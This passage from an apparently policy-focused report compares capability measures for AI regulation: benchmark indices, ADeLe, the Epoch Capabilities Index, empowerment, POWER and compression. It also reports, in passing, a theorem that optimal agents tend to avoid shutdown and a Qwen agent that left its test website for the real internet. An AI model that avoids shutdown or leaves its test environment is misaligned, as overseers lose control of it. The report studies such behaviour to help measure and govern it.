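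The index ranks some models differently than compute does. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83, well above the line, while Llama 3.1 405B scores only 0.52 despite taking more than ten times as much compute. If GPT-4o is a sensible place for the line, a trigger based on this index would correct the error that a compute threshold makes with this pair.

Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept, and some of the study's other results are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than V3, ranks third from last because it repeatedly reached the length limit before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, well ahead of GPT-4o. These faulty rows were also used to calculate the weights. With a real trigger, someone would have to check for such errors before a score had legal effect.

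To test how stable the ranking was, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the scores and compared the rankings before and after. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. With noise of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.97, meaning only 9 of the 528 pairs switched.

They call the method robust enough for practical purposes, but a trigger needs more than a stable ranking, because it has to put models near the threshold on the correct side. Noise of that size on all four tests typically shifts a model's index by about 0.13. Mistral Large, a French company's model, is 0.05 below the threshold. If the threshold were held fixed, this noise would move the model above it about one time in three.

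The method is inexpensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six tests within these limits would cost at most $6,000 per model, plus up to 18 days of work. Testing 500 models would cost up to $3 million in computing, far less than giving each a $1 million examination for dangerous capabilities. This weakens the argument that only compute is cheap enough to serve as a first filter, though the score still comes too late for duties that apply during training.

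They would reduce the cost further by testing in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests, and similar cut-offs would apply at 40% for GPQA-diamond and 45% for MATH-level-5. These figures are only illustrative, but the cut-offs have to be consistent with the formula. If the first model in the table had scored 39% on GPQA-diamond, its index would be 1.01, above the threshold. But if failing either cut-off ends the testing, nobody would calculate that index.

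### Rating what each question demands

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject simple averages of benchmark scores because a percentage of correct answers depends on how hard the questions are, and multiple-choice tests with few options reward guessing. Their study, also written for the Joint Research Centre, is about which models count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act rather than which of them pose systemic risk, but the method could serve either purpose.

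Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) is a procedure that rates how much of each ability a question requires. Finding one date in a long contract, for instance, requires a lot of attention but almost no mathematics. Researchers write a scoring guide for each ability, and a language model applies the guides to more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Human reviewers have checked the ratings.

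Burden and colleagues measure four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. To measure a model's quantitative reasoning, for example, they group questions by how much of it each one demands. At each level, they discard any question that demands more than that level of some other ability, so that a model does not fail a mathematics question because the text was hard to follow. The model's ability is the level at which it answers half the remaining questions correctly.

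Burden and colleagues would also tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in ten could answer a level-1 question, one in a hundred a level-2 question, and so on. This makes the levels easy to interpret, but it becomes impractical at the top, because confirming that a question is at level 5 would require testing around 100,000 people. The researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts instead, so the scale would be least certain for the models that a frontier law mainly targets.

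Someone must then combine the ability scores into one decision. Burden and colleagues compared three averages on 15 models. The arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, while the geometric mean, and even more the harmonic mean, penalises weak abilities. For most models the three averages differed by less than 0.1. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84.

The threshold mattered far more than the choice of average. By the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models passed at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Switching to either of the other averages changed none of these results. An alternative rule, which requires a model to reach the threshold in a minimum number of abilities, was more sensitive, because changing that minimum by one could change the status of several models.

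Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 matches what experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their own table, so it would miss the threshold. Setting a threshold by intuition is risky because a difference of 0.1 can change how a model is classified.

The same table shows that the method can detect the effects of distillation. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scores 4.40, above both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, although the distillation added very little to its training compute.

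ADeLe is also more task-free than a fixed exam because the regulator can replace the questions and keep the scale, though people still choose the abilities and write the scoring guides. Burden and colleagues report that the ratings predict well which new questions a model will answer correctly. This is some evidence that the scale measures more than success on one set of questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

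Both European methods assume that every model takes the same tests. In practice, developers run different tests on different models, and nobody runs new tests on old models. Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams, and they usually solve it with item response theory, which estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together from whatever results exist.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which it updates as new results appear. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

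Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model's expected score rises from 39% to 59% as its capability goes from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a steeper slope, it rises from 25% to 72%. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but it is informative over a narrower range.

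The software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports every other model's score with an uncertainty range. The range is useful for a legal trigger because a law could, for instance, apply duties only when the whole range lies above the threshold.

Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. A regulator would need a scale with roughly this property to enforce a limit on capability growth, such as the one the SAFE AI Act draft proposes. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* cautions that a scale can be linear in this sense without being linear in the things people care about. Ten more points might add far more danger at one level than at another.

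Epoch AI estimates all the scores in the index together, so a model's score can shift when somebody tests a different model. A company could therefore become subject to the law without changing anything. A regulator could limit these shifts to once a year by fixing the data on a set date, but a model near the threshold might still cross it at each revision.

Small shifts matter because leading models are close together. Using a different scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, equivalent to four or five months of progress. A threshold near the frontier would therefore have to separate models only a few months apart.

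### How much the choice of tests matters

Hobbhahn and colleagues write that the capability behind the scores seems "fairly independent from the benchmarks used". If so, an index built from human-chosen tasks would be nearly as good as a task-free measure, because any reasonable choice of tasks would give the same result. Psychologists make a similar argument about intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on others, which suggests a general factor behind them all.

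AI benchmarks show the same pattern. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between those from the same category. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, the first principal component explained 69% of the variation in scores. Removing any one of the four tests left tau above 0.91.

A standard formula shows what such correlations imply. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, then the averages of two separate sets of k benchmarks correlate at

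k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.68, average scores on two separate sets of four benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.89. Two regulators who picked entirely different sets would therefore rank models in much the same way.

But the correlations depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that they are higher when the models span many years, because models that are years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and mathematical skill are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. A trigger has to separate models of about the same age. Suppose the correlation between benchmarks within one generation of models is only 0.3. Scores on two sets of four tests would then correlate at just 0.63, and whether a model met the trigger would often depend on which tests were chosen. With 40 tests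 in each set, the correlation would be back to 0.94, which is a good reason to use a large suite like Epoch AI's rather than four tests.

Models of the same generation differ in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension explains most of the data, and jokingly calls the leftover pattern "Claudiness". A regulator would raise Claude models in the ranking by adding more coding tests and lower them by adding more image tests.

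Some of the apparent differences between models may also be noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement error in the combined scores. They write that it is often unclear whether a higher rank reflects a real difference in capability.

All these correlations come from tests that researchers thought worth writing, and mostly from models that companies built to be good at many things, so they do not show how the index would treat an unusual model. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A model trained to break into computer networks and do little else could stay below a general threshold. Because of the general factor, an index is fairly insensitive to which existing tests go into it, but it still depends on the range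 of abilities those tests cover, and adding more tests of the same kind does not widen that range.

### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that its scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, this usually takes one to three years. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the ceiling, which may be below 100% if the answer key contains errors.

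Their own basket of benchmarks has quickly become dated. In their results, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. They thought it plausible that HumanEval had stopped distinguishing between the leading models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro was nearly saturated under elaborate prompting. They described GPQA-diamond as clearly unsaturated in February 2025, when the best score in their table was 72%, but Google reported 92% for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

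Under the index's formula, a perfect model would score 4.90, about half a point more than a model with 95% on every test, which would score 4.39. By comparison, GPT-4o and o3-mini are more than two points apart. The four-test index can still identify models that are better than GPT-4o, but it can hardly distinguish among today's best.

Whether saturation matters depends on what the law is meant to cover. SB 1047's clause referred to a fixed level of performance, and a saturated test can still show that a model has passed it. The AI Act refers to the most advanced models, so its threshold has to rise as they improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already have been a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. They recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the reference model every six months, which is faster than many U.S. agencies can change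 a rule.

Replacing a test also changes the scale, so a score of 0.99 would no longer mean what it did, and the regulator would have to run the reference model again. The ECI handles this better because models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. But Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. The estimates are therefore least certain for the tests a regulator would need to separate the most advanced models.

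## Measures of option space

Measures of option space are based on the idea that a more capable system can steer its surroundings into more states, whatever its user wants from it. They do not require graded tests, unlike a capability index, which depends on the range of abilities its tests cover.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a single measure that any animal or robot could use to judge which situations are worth being in. They observed that money for a person, social rank for a chimpanzee and sugar for a bacterium all bring more options. Counting available actions would not measure these options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

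They therefore borrowed from the mathematics of communication. The agent's actions are the message sent, and what its sensors register later is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions.

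An agent with two buttons, each of which reliably produces its own outcome, has an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With five such buttons, it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Now suppose that each of two buttons produces the other's outcome 10% of the time. Knowing which button the agent pressed still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so empowerment falls by almost half, to 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If those 10% of presses produce an error message instead, empowerment is 0.9 bits, because an outcome never suggests that the agent pressed the wrong button.

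*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early research, describes a simulated maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the open, the agent can reach five squares in one step, which gives it an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives it 1.58 bits. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most cramped positions to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the best ones.

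The evaluator chooses the number of steps, and a long horizon can make the measure useless. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead can reach every square from every other, so the measure has the same value, 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Long horizons also take a lot of computation, because with five actions available at each step, ten steps already allow nearly ten million sequences.

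Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another of the simulations, an agent could push a box but not see it, and the box did not affect the agent's empowerment. Once the agent could see the box, its empowerment rose near the box, although it could do nothing new. A test harness that shows an AI system more of the results of its actions would raise the system's score in the same way.

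### POWER

Empowerment counts control whether or not it is useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define an alternative measure, POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It measures how well an agent could do at many different goals. They defined it in order to prove that for most goals the best strategy keeps options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

They describe a goal as a reward R for being in each state. For each goal, they take the most reward that any strategy could collect from the agent's current state s, written V*, and then average over goals:

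POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With five states to choose from, POWER is 5/6. Empowerment in these three cases is 0, 1 and 2.32 bits.

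Empowerment and a goal-based measure of power can disagree completely when most of an agent's options are worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies how much power a person keeps when a machine assists them. In one example, the person has four possible goals. One interface gives them seven switches to flip over three steps, which amounts to 9 bits of empowerment, but no combination of switches achieves any of the goals. Another interface gives them 3.70 bits and lets them achieve whichever goal they choose. In random environments without such useless switches, the two measures ranked about four in five pairs of situations the same way.

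POWER avoids this error, but someone has to decide which goals count and how much weight each gets. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, if the only goal included is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. POWER requires more such decisions than empowerment does, and in that sense it is less task-free.

POWER also assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that there is always some strategy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say everyone has the power to win the lottery. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) avoids this assumption by basing a related measure on a model of how people actually behave.

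### Potential and effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never find, so it can fail to distinguish a capable agent from a weak one. If a regulator gave a leading model and a very weak one the same web browser, the two would have the same empowerment because both could press the same keys.

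*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this maximum potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries about its future. The two are easy to confuse. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, and says that the agent with a key has more of it even if that agent never leaves. Under the paper's own formula, though, a key that the agent never uses adds nothing.

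A law that uses empowerment as a trigger would have to specify which kind. Potential empowerment describes the access a system has been given, such as its tools and passwords. It could support a rule about which systems may run a power station, but it can't distinguish a frontier model from an ordinary one.

Effective empowerment depends on the model only through its recorded behaviour. A system that could delete a company's files but never does so scores no higher for having that ability. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation scores zero, however good the action is, because knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that pursuing a goal conflicts with maximising information, which requires randomness. A tester therefore has to give the system varied instructions to bring out varied behaviour.

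A legislator worried about misuse would probably want something in between, namely the highest effective empowerment that anyone could elicit from a given model. Ji and colleagues train an agent to carry out many distinct skills and estimate how reliably an observer could tell from the results which skill it used. This gives only a lower bound on potential empowerment, since the training may have missed some skills. A regulator can therefore use it to show that a model is above a threshold, but never that it is below.

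### Estimating it from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces EELMA, a method for measuring the effective empowerment of systems that read and write text. Earlier methods counted how often each action led from one state to another. Counting fails with text because it treats different descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", as different states.

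From each recorded run of an agent, EELMA takes the text the agent saw at some moment, the action it then took, and the text it saw a random number of steps later, with shorter gaps more likely than longer ones. EELMA does not record the agent's goals or whether it succeeded. Song and colleagues did give the agents tasks, including extra ones written by a language model, so that they would do varied things.

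A language model then turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network reduces the embedding to 32 numbers. Two descriptions of the same state should end up close together.

The last stage estimates how much the action reveals about what comes later. Song and colleagues train neural networks on a matching exercise, in which they must pick the true later text out of a batch of 256, mostly taken from other runs. In one version the networks see only the current text, and in the other they also see the action. The difference between the two scores estimates

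log₂ [P(later text | current text, action) / P(later text | current text)]

and the average over all the records is the agent's effective empowerment. Suppose an agent is on a login page, and its runs reach the administrator's panel from there 10% of the time. If that rises to 80% once we know that the agent typed a particular password, the ratio is 8 and this step contributes 3 bits.

The scores equal the true logarithms only up to an error that may not cancel out, and some estimates are negative, which true mutual information never is. Song and colleagues tested the method on two small games where they could also calculate the answer directly, a grid with movable boxes and the disk-stacking puzzle Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions at random, the typical error of the counting method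 was 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

In the games, the score also depended on the whole system, not just the model. Without the instruction to reason before acting, an agent's score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Scoring the whole system partly addresses the Carnegie Endowment's complaint that model-based triggers ignore the surrounding software. But a law would have to specify the prompt, memory and tools, or the same model could be above the threshold in one setup and below it in another.

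Once the records exist, the calculation takes little compute and requires no answer key. Training took about four hours on one chip, and for web browsing it added about 5% to the cost of running the agents.

### How well the scores track performance

Song and colleagues hypothesize that effective empowerment is a proxy for general capability. They rely on an earlier theorem that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for average success if every state is equally likely to be somebody's goal and some other conditions hold. Most pages on the real web are nobody's goal, so experiments are needed to determine whether the link holds there.

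Song and colleagues ran the experiment on WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing AI agents. It includes copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit, an online shop ("Shopping"), and the pages its staff use to manage it ("Shopping Admin"). The agents used three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers measured performance by a discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it took.

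The rank correlation between empowerment and this reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, but there was no relationship in Shopping. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty in Shopping was reasoning about prices, not reaching the right pages. This seriously limits the measure's use to a regulator, because much of what legislators fear from AI, such as help with designing a weapon, also involves reasoning.

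The high correlations come from only four models, and the detailed results are less impressive. This table shows the estimates in bits for the OpenAI models, their average over the four sites, and the share of all tasks completed.

| Model | GitLab | Reddit | Shopping Admin | Shopping | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 14.0% |
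| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 10.8% |
| o3 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 15.1% |

GPT-4o has the highest score on every site, although o3 completed the most tasks. The average score of o3 is no higher than that of GPT-4o-mini, which completed the fewest. This is partly because o3 was often slow, which lowers its discounted reward. A regulator would care more about whether a system can do something dangerous than about how many clicks it needs.

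When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39. The simpler measures they tried, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, reached at most 0.16. But with 16 points, a rank correlation must be about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. On the airline tasks, the scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did performance. This is weak evidence, because three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the best and worst pass rates differed by only about three of the 50 tasks.

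In the retail part, the order was reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of the tasks, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. Each invalid command led predictably to its own message, so the smaller models' EELMA scores indicated a good deal of control. The measure is therefore meaningful only for systems competent enough to act purposefully, and it could rank very incompetent systems above mediocre ones.

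Qwen2.5-32B had an unexpectedly high score on the imitation Reddit site for another reason. In 43 of its 106 runs it left the site for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit, where it found more varied pages but failed its tasks. The high score is consistent with the definition, because a system that can reach the open internet does have more options. Some regulators would want to know that a system can do this. But the score doesn't distinguish a system that escapes its test on purpose from one that gets lost.

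The most promising result for regulation came from a version of the Shopping Admin site in which the agent had to find the password and log in by itself. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA gave typing a valid password an average score of 0.15 bits and typing an invalid one −0.11, without any prior information that passwords matter. A monitor built this way might detect a system gaining a kind of access that no list of dangerous tasks had included.

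All four models in the WebArena study are far behind the best models of late 2026, and no OpenAI model completed more than about one task in six on any site. Frontier laws are concerned with systems that complete most of their tasks, and it is not yet known whether effective empowerment can rank those systems.

### Choosing the environment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, come closer than most to a regulatory use. They propose grading AI systems by empowerment and choosing governance controls to suit the grade. In their worked example, a T-shaped maze where the agent has three actions and four possible observations, empowerment separates three grades of agency. But a real system works in many places at once, and its empowerment differs in each.

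The main objection to using empowerment as a legal trigger is that the score describes an agent in a particular environment, much as an exam score describes a model's answers to particular questions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) makes this explicit by defining empowerment as a function of the set of allowed behaviours and the environment, so a score can't be calculated without specifying an environment.

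If a law set the threshold at 0.45 bits, all three models in the table above would exceed it in Shopping, but only GPT-4o would exceed it on the other sites. A regulator could change which models the law covers by measuring them on a different website.

Someone also has to decide which parts of the environment count. Ji and colleagues tested their agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and measured empowerment only over the items the agent was carrying. If they had included health and hunger, an agent could have raised its score by learning to injure itself by precise amounts. In a simulated football game, they tried counting every joint of the player's body and then only the position of the ball. These decisions were sensible, but they depended on a judgment about what matters in each game.

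The regulator no longer has to choose tasks but must choose environments, which raises the same problem. Of the two models described at the start, one translates and the other can break into computer networks. In a text editor, their scores might be much the same. To find that the second can do more, the regulator has to test both on a network, and so must already suspect that networks are where the danger lies. The measure could therefore miss dangers that nobody had thought of, which a task-free measure was supposed to catch.

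Some dangers would be hard to measure in any environment of this kind. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment leaves out a system's influence on what others believe and decide. For example, a model that explains to a terrorist how to culture a pathogen changes very little in its own surroundings.

Still, choosing an environment requires fewer judgments than choosing an exam. One imitation website contains thousands of possible tasks, including many its builders never considered, and nobody has to mark the answers. In the password experiment, for example, the same software identified a dangerous step that was not on any list.

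### A published distribution of environments

The best reply to the objection is to stop looking for the right environment and average over many. A regulator would publish a computer program that generates environments, together with the probability of each kind. For every test it would draw a new sample, and the legal score would be the average:

Score = Σ p(e) × E(e)

Here p(e) is the probability of environment e, and E(e) is the system's effective empowerment in it. People would still choose the probabilities, but the choice would be public, and companies and critics could argue about it before the rule took effect. Developers could not prepare for particular environments, because nobody would know which ones the program would draw. Universal intelligence, a theoretical score, extends the same idea to all computable environments.

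Yang and colleagues built a small generator of this kind, Disempower-Grid. It produces grids containing a user, an AI assistant and a bystander, and anyone can set the size of the grid and the number of walls and boxes. They used it to study how often an assistant that increases its user's empowerment reduces the bystander's. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on conditions such as the assistant's objective and abilities. Publishing a generator makes its settings visible, but the result can still depend heavily on them.

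The number of environments needed depends on how much a system's score varies between them. To estimate an average to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, one needs about

n = (1.96 × σ / m)²

environments, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. GPT-4o's four scores in WebArena have a standard deviation of 0.13 bits. If that is typical, it takes about 25 environments to get within 0.05 bits and about 160 to get within 0.02. At 200 runs per environment and an illustrative $1 per run, testing one system would cost $5,000 or $32,000. The lower figure is close to the $6,000 limit for the six benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, and both are far below the $1 million assumed earlier for a full examination of dangerous capabilities.

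Building the environments would cost more. A program can draw thousands of grids in seconds, but somebody has to build each convincing imitation of a bank or a hospital network. At an illustrative $50,000 each, 160 of them would cost $8 million. Regulators could spread this cost across all the systems they test, though they would need new environments whenever the old ones leaked or became too easy. Like a benchmark, an environment can become too easy, because a system that controls everything in it can't score any higher.

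Averaging would also give environments with many possible outcomes more weight than their probabilities suggest, because they yield more bits. The natural correction is to divide each score by the maximum any agent could achieve in that environment. Song and colleagues made this comparison in their games, but nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a realistic website.

An average can also hide a system's strength in one kind of environment. If computer networks make up 2% of the distribution, a system that scores 3 bits higher than its rivals there, and the same everywhere else, gains only 0.06 bits overall. In a sample of 25 environments, that gain is barely more than the margin of error, and about 60% of such samples would include no networks. A regulator could give networks more weight, but it would first have to decide that they matter more than other environments.

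## Measures based on compression

Measuring how few bits a model needs to encode new text requires only the text, not environments. Developers already calculate nearly the same number throughout training.

### From prediction to bits per character

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. They can use arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. The sender keeps the segment for the token that actually comes next, divides it in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final segment identifies the whole text, because the receiver can retrace the divisions with the same model.

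If the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final segment is 1/64 wide, and picking it out takes about log₂ 64, or 6, bits. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts well compresses well. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the total number of bits is the loss that developers minimise in training. Developers usually state this loss in nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

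Loss per token is a misleading way to compare models, because each developer cuts text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but a text contains fewer of them. Bits per character corrects for this:

Bits per character = L / (ln 2 × c)

Here L is the loss in nats per token and c is the average number of characters per token. A model with a loss of 2.0 and 4.5 characters per token needs 2.0 / (0.693 × 4.5), or 0.64 bits per character. A model with a loss of 1.6 and 3.5 characters per token needs 0.66 bits per character. The second model has the lower loss but compresses worse, so a law that set its threshold in raw loss would rank the two in the wrong order. A developer could also change a model's score by changing how it splits text into tokens.

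Some researchers measure compression in bits per byte rather than bits per character. This makes little difference in English, where most characters take one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three, so a law would have to specify the unit. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), the common compression program gzip reduces Wikipedia text from 8 bits per byte to 2.58, and a language model trained on modest hardware reduces it to 0.85.

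### The theory behind the measure

The idea that good compression is a sign of intelligence comes from older theory. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines the forecasts of every possible prediction program. It weights each program by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Its encoding of a text is longer than any single program's by at most the length of that program, however long the text is.

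The minimum description length principle applies similar reasoning to the choice between real models. It selects the model that minimises the sum of the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to encode the data using it. Memorising the data doesn't reduce this total, because the memorised data make the model's description longer.

Large language models compress small amounts of data very badly if the size of the model is counted. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, to compress 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. But the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and counting it raises the figure to about 14,000%. Practical measures therefore leave out the size of the model. This suits a regulator, who cares about what a model can do rather than how compactly it can be stored, but it also removes the penalty for memorising data.

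Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the theory from predicting to acting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent earns in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. The score is therefore a weighted average over environments, like the one a regulator might publish for empowerment, but a formula sets the weights.

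Nobody can compute this score, because it is a sum of infinitely many terms and depends on identifying shortest programs. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a usable version that draws random programs in a very simple programming language, runs each as an environment for a limited number of steps, and averages the agent's rewards.

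*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. This objection is important for a legal trigger because the score would hardly change if an agent learned to break into a realistic computer network. Such a network takes many thousands of bits more to describe than a simple counting game, and an environment that takes 20 more bits counts about a millionth as much in the score.

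### The evidence that compression tracks capability

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a model's ability to compress data extends beyond the kind it was trained on. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech, cut into short pieces. Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0% (these figures are from the results table; the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a specialised image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. But a small model trained only on Wikipedia, which compressed text to 17.0%, made the images more than twice as large. A good score on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

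In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the bits per character that 31 public models needed to compress recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They also tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Across the general-purpose models, average bits per character and average benchmark score had a correlation of −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because the training data for those models probably included some of the test questions. The Qwen models scored higher than their compression predicted, which suggests that compression is harder to inflate by training on a benchmark than benchmark scores are.

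The test is also very cheap. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters. At 4.5 characters per token and two operations per parameter per token, processing that much text with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 23 minutes of H100 time. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs less than a dollar, compared with up to $6,000 for Hobbhahn and colleagues' six benchmarks.

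Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. When they used a wider set of coding tasks and briefly trained each model to answer in the right format, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the coding score. On such a curve, the same reduction in bits per character corresponds to a larger gain in score for better models, so a threshold near the frontier would need a more precise measurement than a lower one.

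Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models on 7,000 pieces of text that they collected in July 2026. The rank correlation between compressed size and accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, was −0.884. Compressed size, as a percentage of the original, followed a curve:

Compressed size = 3.20 × P^(−0.29) + 5.33

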